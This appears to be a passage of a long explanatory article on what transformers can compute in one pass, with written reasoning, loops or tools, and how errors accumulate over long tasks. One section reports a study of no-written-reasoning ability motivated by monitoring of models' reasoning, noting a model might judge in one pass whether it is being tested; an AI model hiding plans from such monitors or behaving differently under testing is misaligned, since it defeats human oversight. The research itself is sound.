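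Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a limit on it in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024), without relying on any unproved assumption. A text-generating transformer with $L$ layers cannot solve their task of composing $L$ functions, given as *n* tokens, if

$$H\,d\,p \;\le\; n^{\,2^{-4L}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of attention operations that run in parallel in each layer, $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and $p$ is the number of bits per entry. Their product measures how much information a position can pass on in one layer. Yuan and colleagues describe a transformer's layers as rounds of messages, with the width of the vectors limiting the size of each message. If the tables are big enough and the messages small enough, a model with one round per function can't get the necessary entries to the right place in time. Chen, Peng and Wu also showed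 that one extra layer makes the task exponentially easier.

The trouble is the exponent. Take a model with 7 billion parameters, 28 layers, 28 parallel attention operations, vectors of 3,584 entries and 16-bit numbers. The left side of the inequality is $28 \times 3584 \times 16$, or about 1.6 million. Solving for *n* gives

$$n \;\ge\; (1.6\times 10^{6})^{2^{112}} \;\approx\; 10^{\,3\times 10^{34}}$$

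The bound therefore applies only to inputs of more than $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. That number has more than $10^{34}$ digits, compared with seven for the length of a million-token context window, and no computer could store an input that long.

Chen, Peng and Wu's proof shows that wider vectors are a very poor substitute for more layers, but it does not predict that any existing model will fail at any question somebody could ask. The bound for a single layer, which Peng's team proved earlier, applies at realistic sizes, but nobody deploys a language model with one layer. These theorems do not explain GPT-4's failures on multistep puzzles of the length Quanta Magazine described, although readers could easily conclude that they do because the magazine presented the two together.

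### Addition and parity are inside TC0

Secondary accounts of the fixed-depth theorem often list tasks it supposedly rules out, but some of the most common examples are wrong. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, wrongly write that constant-depth transformers cannot compute multi-digit addition.

People learn to add by carrying from right to left, one column at a time, but a circuit can work out all the carries at once. A column receives a carry if some column to its right has digits that add up to at least ten, and every column in between adds up to at least nine. In 2748 + 1256, the units add up to 14, which creates a carry, and the tens and hundreds each add up to 9, which passes it along. The circuit can work out the carry into the thousands column directly from the three columns to its right, without first computing the carry into the hundreds. The thousands digit is then 2 + 1 + 1 = 4,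 and the answer is 4004. Longer numbers have more columns to check but need no more stages, so addition is in AC0, an even smaller class than TC0.

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. It lies outside AC0 but inside TC0, where threshold gates can compare the count with every number up to *n* at once. So the theorem doesn't rule out a transformer that computes parity, and David Chiang and Peter Cholak built one in 2022. Roughly, one layer averages the string, which gives the number of ones divided by *n*. The next layer finds the position whose number matches the count, and reads from its positional encoding whether that number is odd or even.

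The belief that transformers can't do parity goes back to Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020). His impossibility proof concerns hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the single position with the highest score and so can't take an average. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* places hard-attention models in AC0, which is why they fail at parity. For softmax attention, which real language models use, Hahn showed only that the influence of any one symbol on the output shrinks as the input gets longer.

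That shrinking influence does make parity hard to learn. In a string of 1,000 symbols, 500 ones and 501 ones give opposite answers, but their averages differ by only a thousandth. A method that takes account of 999 of the symbols is no more accurate than a coin toss, so coming close to the right method doesn't improve the model's score in training. Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that transformers that compute functions like this occupy isolated points among the possible settings of the weights, where a small change ruins the result. This is a learnability limit. Better training data or a better positional encoding can move a limit of this kind, as happened with the 100-digit additions described earlier, but not an expressivity limit.

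Multiplication is also in TC0, because it reduces to adding many shifted copies of one number, and majority gates can add them all at once. A fixed-depth circuit can therefore multiply numbers of any length. In tests by Dziri's team, GPT-4's multiplication accuracy fell from 59% on three-digit numbers to 4% on four-digit ones, which became the best-known failure of the GPT-4 era. The drop reflects what those models had and had not learned in training rather than a shortage of steps, since eight digits of input are far below the lengths at which the theorems apply. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

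### Three minutes of work without writing

The theorems provide so little information about particular tasks that the only way to find out what models can do without writing out their reasoning is to measure it. In June 2026, Ward, Gould and Woodruff, with colleagues at Redwood Research and several other groups, published the broadest attempt so far, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related topics. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

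The researchers then estimated how long each question takes a person who has a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. For each AI model they fitted a curve that relates the chance of a right answer to this time *t*:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log t)}},\qquad t_{50}=e^{a/b}$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time $t_{50}$ at which its curve passes through one half.

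GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. In two years, a three-minute horizon would grow to about six minutes at the slow end of that interval and about an hour at the fast end. The researchers' middle projection is 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

As a check, they also measured difficulty without using human times. They had o3-mini, an older reasoning model, attempt each question eight times, and took the fewest reasoning tokens that led to a right answer. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could answer without written reasoning questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the figure doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). This interval is narrower partly because the researchers did not model uncertainty in the token counts.

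The three-minute figure overstates how much reasoning models do to the extent that they have stored the answers. Some of the questions test factual recall, and a person may need minutes to work out something a model has stored. Ward and colleagues think their headline figure tracks reasoning "well, but imperfectly". The human times are also uncertain, because the researchers had real timings for only some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. Using only questions with measured times gives a similar doubling time of 349 days, but with a wider interval of 166 to 1,883 days.

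Other problems lower the estimate. Reasoning models have little practice answering immediately, and might do better with more suitable prompts. The researchers therefore call their result a lower bound on what models can work out without writing down their reasoning. They measured it because developers read models' written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, and a plan that fits in a single pass leaves no such reasoning to check. They think three minutes may be enough for a model to decide whether it is being tested, but probably not for elaborate long-term scheming. They do not claim that current models hide their reasoning.

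The horizon is an average over very different tasks, which is the main caution when deciding what to rely on a model for. A person who needs three seconds per swap can follow the ball through 60 swaps in three minutes, but GPT-5.5 may not have an even chance of doing so in one pass, because each swap depends on the result of the one before. Three minutes spent recognizing a pattern or weighing up a paragraph may involve very few such dependent steps, and a model can do much of that work in parallel.

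Progress has also been slower when models can't write out their reasoning. Earlier work on software tasks, in which models could reason at length, found a doubling time of 182 days, about half the doubling time without written reasoning. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning.

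## What written reasoning and tools add

A model that writes out its reasoning can spread its work over many passes. For example, it can track a ball hidden under one of five cups by writing down the ball's position after each swap. A fixed number of layers is then enough for any number of swaps that fits in the context window.

### One swap per token

Suppose the ball starts at position 2 and the swaps are 2 with 5, 1 with 3, 4 with 5, and 1 with 4. The model writes the ball's position after each swap as 5, 5, 4, 1. To produce the third number, it looks up the last number it wrote (5) and the third swap (4 with 5), then applies the swap using a small table. The ten-thousandth number takes no more layers than the first. A thousand swaps take a thousand passes this way, while the pairing method takes only ten rounds but must fit them all into the model's layers.

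The written numbers serve as memory and also let the model do more steps in sequence. A transformer keeps the vectors it computed at earlier positions, but layer 10, for example, can read only what layer 9 produced there. If a result first appears in the top layer, later computation can use it only after the model writes it down as a token, which then becomes input to the first layer.

### How much the length matters

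Theorists classify written reasoning by how its length grows with the length *n* of the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results for transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision:

| Tokens of reasoning | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
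| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can solve |

The results in the linear and polynomial rows assume an idealized attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions. The result for unlimited length has also been proved for the softmax attention that real models use.

Written reasoning of logarithmic length adds so little because a circuit can check every possible sequence in parallel. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens, each a 0 or a 1, before it answers a question about a million-token input. There are only about a million such sequences. A circuit could test them all at once, each with its own copy of the model, then select the one the model would actually write and read off the answer. This circuit is about a million times larger than the model but hardly any deeper. With 1,000 written tokens,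 it would need 2^1000 copies, which is too many for this argument to work.

The last two rows depend on simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Its head moves along a tape one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table uses the machine's current state and the symbol in the cell to determine what to write, which state comes next and which way to move. A transformer has nowhere to keep the tape, so it writes a log instead, with one token per step for the new state, the symbol and the move. The current state is in the last token. To find the symbol under the head, the model

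1. adds up all the moves so far, which gives the head's position,
2. finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position, and
3. reads the symbol that it wrote there.

For example, suppose the machine writes A in cell 0 and moves right, writes B in cell 1 and moves right, then writes C in cell 2 and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is now at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote B, so the symbol is B. Adding up the moves is the hard part for a transformer, because attention computes averages. It gives the position as 1/3 after three steps, but would give 1/5 for the same cell after five. The proof solves this with layer normalization, a rescaling operation that can cancel the division by the number of steps.

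Polynomial length can still be far too long in practice. A method that takes *n*³ steps would need a billion tokens for an input of 1,000, about a thousand times a million-token context window.

The table also implies lower bounds on how much a model must write. If TC0 and NC1 are different, following five cups takes more than logarithmically many tokens. Some problems provably need cubic time, so reasoning of linear length can't solve them, and this result doesn't depend on a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite Bavandpour and colleagues, who derived lower bounds for a range of natural algorithmic problems. Those bounds assume hard attention, so they may be too pessimistic about real models. By the counting argument, a hard-attention model needs more than logarithmically many tokens for parity, while a softmax model in principle needs none.

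### Large gains in mathematics, small ones on knowledge questions

These theorems, like those about single passes, concern inputs that grow without limit. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) measured the effect of written reasoning at ordinary lengths. Three open models answered the same questions under two conditions. In one, the prompt asked for a direct answer and the software cut the model off after 32 tokens (64 for MATH and 256 for programs). In the other, the prompt asked for reasoning and the limit was 2,048 tokens. Kurtulush used 800 questions from each benchmark except HumanEval, which has only 164.

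| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice questions) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

The figures are the percentage points that written reasoning added. Comparing problems within GSM8K gives better evidence than comparing benchmarks, because its questions are more alike. Without reasoning, the largest model solved 54.2% of one-step problems and 18.0% of those with four to six steps. With reasoning, it solved 97.9% and 91.5%. The gains were still 60 to 65 points on versions with new names and numbers, so the models were not simply remembering the answers.

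The link to the theory is weaker because the complexity labels are heuristic. Kurtulush treated the two mathematics benchmarks as "P-complete", the hardest kind of polynomial-time problem, and the multiple-choice ones as TC0. When a different model checked the finer labels behind these, it agreed on only 1.5% of the ARC questions. "P-complete" also seems wrong for GSM8K, because complexity classes describe what happens as problems grow, and GSM8K problems have only two to eight steps. Even arithmetic expressions of unlimited length are, as far as anyone knows, much easier than P-complete problems.

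The small gains on multiple choice have other possible explanations. The models already scored 69% to 95% without reasoning, which left little room to improve, and the questions may have been in their training data. Kurtulush had predicted that extra writing would lower these scores, but it didn't. The smallest model's large drop on HumanEval remains unexplained. Still, the general pattern agrees with a much larger analysis that Kurtulush cites, in which Sprague and colleagues traced 95% of the gain from reasoning on MMLU to questions where an equals sign appears in the question or the model's response.

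The three models date from 2024 and don't reason unless asked, so the sizes of their gains are a poor guide to current systems. The study also can't separate the benefit of writing down intermediate results from that of doing more computation, because a transformer does both by producing tokens.

### Adding steps without words

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, give the model more room for parallel work. But the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they carry no results back to the bottom layer. This is why transformers padded with filler tokens stay within TC0.

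Looped models add sequential steps by reusing their layers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares them with written reasoning by treating a computation as a network of intermediate results. Written reasoning produces these results one at a time, so its length depends on the number of results. A looped model can compute every result whose inputs are ready in the same loop, so it needs only as many loops as there are steps in the longest chain of dependent results.

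Xu and Sato trained small models of both kinds to combine 64 rearrangements, a task of the same type as the five cups. The looped model scored 0.8% with four loops and 100% with six, the number of rounds the pairing method needs for 64 items. The model that wrote out its steps scored 0.8% with 16 steps and 100% with 32.

To achieve these savings, a looped model in Xu and Sato's construction has to be large enough to hold all the intermediate results, while a model that writes them down can stay the same size. Each loop also recomputes the whole sequence, but modern hardware does this efficiently enough that the waiting time is similar.

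A looped model's hidden computation is deterministic, so it also can't make random choices while it reasons. A model that reasons in writing can make them by sampling its tokens. Random choices can be used to estimate counts. For example, to estimate how many ways there are to colour a map so that no neighbours match, a program can try random colourings and see how often they work. Xu and Sato proved that written reasoning can approximate some counts that hidden reasoning can't, on the unproved assumption that randomness helps with such problems.

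In latent reasoning designs such as Coconut, the model uses its final vector as the next input instead of choosing a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 3,584 sixteen-bit numbers can hold about 57,000. The vector can represent several partial answers at once, whereas choosing a token would commit the model to one. However, people can't read the vector, and Xu and Sato found Coconut harder to train than a looped model.

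Letting a model carry more information forward doesn't always make it more accurate. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) built a small looped transformer for puzzles and tested it on Sudoku-Extreme, a large collection of very hard Sudokus. It solved 99.9% of the puzzles with 16 loops per pass and 48% with one. Between passes, the model keeps an explicit list of the digits still possible in each cell. When the researchers had it carry its hidden vectors forward as well, accuracy fell by 25 points. They tried only two such designs and didn't train either across several passes, so a better one may exist.

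Diffusion language models start with a text full of blanks and fill in many positions in each pass. They can be quick, and because they sample tokens, they can also use randomness. But a token can't depend on the others chosen in the same pass, so a model solving a Sudoku might put a 7 in two cells of the same row. Early versions could not correct such mistakes. Davis and colleagues describe a newer method that can blank out tokens again and rewrite them. Each pass still adds only a fixed number of sequential steps, so a diffusion model that finishes in very few passes loses much of the benefit of written reasoning.

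### Handing the work to a program

With a code tool, the model writes a program, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output as more tokens. The same few lines of code can track the ball through ten thousand swaps or a million. The model still has to state the problem correctly, pass on the data and read the result.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, proposed a rule for when to hand work to a solver. They tested twelve models on tasks that require an exact record of a changing state. In the main task, the model had to turn one ordering of a list into another by swapping adjacent items. Even with written reasoning, accuracy fell below 50% once the shortest solution reached a certain length, which ranged from 19 to 31 swaps across the models. They call this length the deterministic horizon and recommend using a solver as the number of steps approaches it. On problems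 that needed more than 20 swaps, models scored 17% to 42% alone and 76% to 94% with a solver.

The comparison supports using tools, but it doesn't support the horizon as a threshold for when to use them. The solver did better at every depth, and Guo and colleagues say that the horizon is not the point where it starts to do better. The horizon also depends on the required success rate. For GPT-4o, their fitted curve gives 22 steps at 50% but only 2.4 at 95%. The solver was an exact search program for this kind of puzzle, while in ordinary use a model may have to write the program and can get it wrong. Even with a perfect solver, the models failed 6% to 24% of the time because of formatting and copying mistakes.

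There is less evidence for the claim that architecture sets the horizon. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions, and its accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, but that could easily be a learnability limit in one small model. Their formula linking the horizon to a model's width comes from four models, and they note that a formula based on the number of parameters fits at least as well. They also estimate that attention has far more total capacity than the task needs. The models are now old, and the reasoning models among them ran at medium effort.

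A doctoral thesis of the same title, by Guo (2026), goes much further and says that past the horizon "no amount of training moves" the accuracy ceiling. Xu and Sato's result is hard to reconcile with this, since their small transformer learned to combine 64 rearrangements perfectly by writing out its steps. (Their task is easier in one respect, because the model receives the moves and doesn't have to choose them.)

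The paper discloses Wu's ties to two AI companies that may profit from tool-using systems. It lists no competing interests for Wu's coauthors, but in the thesis Guo describes helping to start both companies and calls Yiu a director of both. If a program can do the exact part of a task and mistakes matter, it is better to use the program at any task length, so this choice doesn't depend on the horizon.

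### Sudoku-Extreme, from 0% to 68%

TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs* reported that leading models scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme, and presented this as a structural limit of the transformer. The author runs Pathway, a company that sells a rival architecture. Pathway advertises a score of 97.4% for its own model, based on internal data, alongside the same 0% scores for language models.

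The zeros come from *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study by Sapient Intelligence, another company with its own architecture. The study reported 0% for o3-mini-high, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, while the company's own model, HRM, solved 55% after training on 1,000 Sudokus of the same kind. This compares a model trained specifically for these puzzles with general-purpose models. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM can fail even on a puzzle with a single empty cell.

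Still, the zeros were probably real. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) also got no correct Sudoku solutions from models of that period. The reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used up their whole allowance on intermediate steps and never gave an answer. Davis and colleagues have since tested newer models, using prompts that offered no tools:

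| Date | Model | Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 200 each |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Because the test had only 50 puzzles, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 79%. The October models ran at high reasoning effort, with up to 100,000 tokens and an hour per puzzle. Davis and colleagues say less about the April settings, so a difference in settings may account for part of the jump. The remaining failures include 14 puzzles on which Claude ran out of tokens and six on which Astra's provider returned an error. Excluding those puzzles, Claude solved 27 of 36 and Astra 34 of 44.

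The claim about architecture also fails, because Davis and colleagues' puzzle model is a transformer. It has 800,000 parameters, and with looping and a search procedure it solved 99.99% of the 422,786 test puzzles. They also trained an ordinary language model, a thousand times larger, to write the finished grid with no reasoning. It solved 56% of easy puzzles with 16 blanks and none of 256 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. The zero scores therefore seem to reflect too few sequential steps, or too few useful ones, and a transformer can get more of them by looping or by writing out its reasoning.

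Writing is an expensive way to get them. Astra used about 28,000 tokens per puzzle, at a cost of $1.42, while an ordinary Sudoku program solves one in a fraction of a second. Writing also works less well on some puzzles than others. On 30-by-30 mazes, the same three models found a shortest path only 12% to 26% of the time. Often the path was slightly too long, or the model wrote a row of 29 characters instead of 30.

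No one seems to have published a Sudoku-Extreme score for a language model with a code tool. Such a model should score close to 100%, since a short program can solve any Sudoku and the TechRadar article concedes that models can write one. The closest test is *Mainstream AI Agents in a Logic Number Puzzle Contest* (Min, 2026), which gave ten free AI products a related kind of number puzzle. The modes that could write and run code clearly did better.

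A solver helps less when the model struggles to enter the puzzle correctly or use the solver's output. In *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 45 of 200 Sudokus given as pictures when told only whether its grid was valid, and 73 when a constraint solver gave it more detailed feedback.

The TechRadar column is more convincing when it points out that a program needs exact rules, which many decisions in medicine and law don't have. A doctor can use software to check a prescription for known drug interactions, but no solver can determine what side effects a patient should accept for a better chance of recovery.

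## Errors over long tasks

Written reasoning and tools let a model take thousands of steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

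Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this argument to single tokens in 2023 and concluded that models that write one token at a time can't stay correct over long answers. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that mistakes can't be undone and that the risk of error at each step is the same regardless of what came before.

### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

Suppose the model notices and repairs 95% of its errors. Only 5% of the 1% then do lasting damage, or one step in 2,000:

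$$(1-0.01\times 0.05)^{100}=0.9995^{100}\approx 0.95$$

With repair, the same task succeeds about 95% of the time instead of 37%. The success rate still declines exponentially as steps are added, but 20 times more slowly. It is 61% at 1,000 steps and less than 1% at 10,000.

GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of the hard Sudokus described earlier, using about 28,000 tokens per puzzle. If a single wrong token had ruined a solution, Astra could have made only about one mistake in every 73,000 tokens to score that well. It more likely tried digits, ran into contradictions and went back, which suggests how much current models depend on recovering from mistakes.

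Sudoku is well suited to repair because a wrong digit eventually breaks a rule and is easy to erase. A test suite can similarly expose mistakes in code. Repair is much harder when nothing exposes the mistake. An agent that mistakenly uses last year's accounts can do every later step correctly and produce a consistent report about the wrong year, and rereading the report won't reveal the problem. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone even if the agent notices the mistake at once. Checking also uses tokens, and a mistaken repair can spoil a step that was right.

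Models have become better at this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, sorted failed runs by two OpenAI models according to what went wrong. GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, and o1, an early reasoning model, in only 2 of 32. But o1 had given up too early in half of its failures. (Its failures were also on harder tasks, because it solved more of the easy ones.)

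Errors can also be correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together. This can be an advantage in a single run. If a model gets every step right in 99 tasks out of 100 and every step wrong in the other, it averages 99% accuracy on steps and also completes 99% of its tasks, however long they are. But trying again doesn't help much, since the second attempt fails where the first one did. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated attempts by the same AI at the same software task. In 83% of cases the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If success had depended only on the AI, the length of the task and luck, they would have expected about 60%.

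### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known experiment on long step-by-step work is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, Apple, June 2025), which tested models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg if needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^N-1$ moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023. The models had to list every move.

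"The Illusion of Thinking," a 2025 paper from Apple, used puzzles of increasing size to compare reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with similar models that answered directly. The direct models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, both scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. The paper concluded that the models had a fundamental limit.

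Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that listed Claude Opus as a coauthor. He objected that long lists of moves run into output limits, and that models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to save space. When he asked for a program that prints the moves, models could handle 15 disks. He also pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, have no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Apple's scoring marked models as failing them.

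Lawsen later said that the comment had started as a joke and contained errors, but he was right about the impossible puzzles. His point about output limits is weaker. The models were already failing at around 10 disks. At roughly ten tokens per move, a solution of that size takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Apple allowed. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated both tests. Models still failed at about eight disks, even when they could work through the solution a few moves at a time. On River Crossing puzzles that had solutions, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

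A constant error rate per move may be enough to explain the sudden collapse. Each added disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of a perfect list. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 73% of puzzles with 5 disks, 28% with 7, 8% with 8, and almost none with 10, so its success rate drops sharply when plotted against the number of disks. A constant error rate would also explain why the algorithm didn't help, since knowing a procedure doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles. Lawsen suggests that they cut the work short because they expected a very long list, which is plausible but rests on a few examples.

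### Mistakes that breed mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps common words to numbers. On each turn, the prompt contains one or more of these words, and the model has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

If accuracy per step stayed constant, a model would have an even chance of a correct total after

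$$n_{50}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. This is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a short test, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

In the experiments, most of the open models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first turn right. Without written reasoning, though, even the best had the wrong total more than half the time within about 15 turns. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. Two possible causes were the growing length of the text and the mistakes in it. To separate them, the researchers wrote artificial histories of the same length with different shares of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make a new one.

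Self-conditioning is the tendency of a language model's earlier errors to make later ones more likely. The model continues text in the manner of what came before, so it can follow a record full of wrong sums with more wrong sums. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in those histories still affected them. Models that reasoned in writing before each answer were not affected. They could also complete far more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 completing more than 1,000.

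### A million moves without an error

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. They made a new call to the model for every move and gave it only the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, so it never saw a history of its own mistakes.

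For each move the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found that these were signs of confusion and more likely to be wrong. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move, the right move gets $k$ votes ahead first with probability

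$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

At an error rate of 0.2% per vote, close to the measured rate, the chance of a perfect run without voting is less than 1 in 10^900. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the error rate falls to about 8 in a billion per move, and the whole run succeeds about 99% of the time. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a longer task needs only slightly more votes per move.

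This is strong evidence against the idea that errors must overwhelm a language model on a long task. However, the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into tiny steps, each with one right answer and needing only a few lines of context. Voting also depends on the right answer being the most common one at every step. If the model usually makes a particular wrong move, extra votes make that mistake more certain. Most long projects can't be divided like this, because much of the work is deciding what the steps should be.

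### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures how models do on whole tasks. It describes difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. For most of its tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, people with the relevant expertise attempt the task while a clock runs, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent, which is a model with a scaffold, then tries each task about six times. For each agent, METR fits the same kind of curve that Ward and colleagues used for work without written reasoning, here in a more convenient form:

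$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

As before, $t$ is the human time. The constant $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A batch of small jobs doesn't count as a long task, so METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The human times come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held for longer work, a 27-hour task would take an experienced maintainer between 1.5 and 5.5 hours.

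METR added longer tasks because the older ones gave unreliable results above 16 hours. In the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the longest horizon was 27 hours, reached by public models on the new tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year. The 2025 study found a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019.

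### From an even chance to 99%

Few people would hand over important work on an even chance. Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work out horizons for higher success rates in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of (human) task time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Success then halves with each further $h$ of task length:

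$$P(\text{success})=2^{-t/h}$$

This is the $p^n$ argument in continuous form, and the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times as long. A 50% horizon of 27 hours would imply horizons of about 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%.

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model implies. Kwa and colleagues found them to be a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes.

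One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for a model. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if each task had a constant failure rate, a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the overall success rate fall faster at first and more slowly later. For example, if half the tasks had nine times the failure rate of the other half, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

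The shape of the curve matters more at higher success rates. The second column below uses Ord's model. The third uses METR's formula, with $\beta$ set so that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, the middle of the range Kwa and colleagues found.

| Required success | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
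| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |

None of the figures below the first row was measured on a current model. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and reliable human times are hard to get for such tasks. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. If a bug made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent could score no higher than 99%.

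The 80% figures have a weakness too. METR (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, noted that its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom separately. Better results on very long tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which can shorten an agent's 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. If so, the gap between them and Ord's model is weak evidence about how agents fail.

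Ord also noticed that people's success rates in METR's data fall more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. Still, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 study succeeded. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that because people also do worse on longer tasks, measuring models at a fixed success rate probably understates how quickly models are approaching human performance.

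### How firm the numbers are

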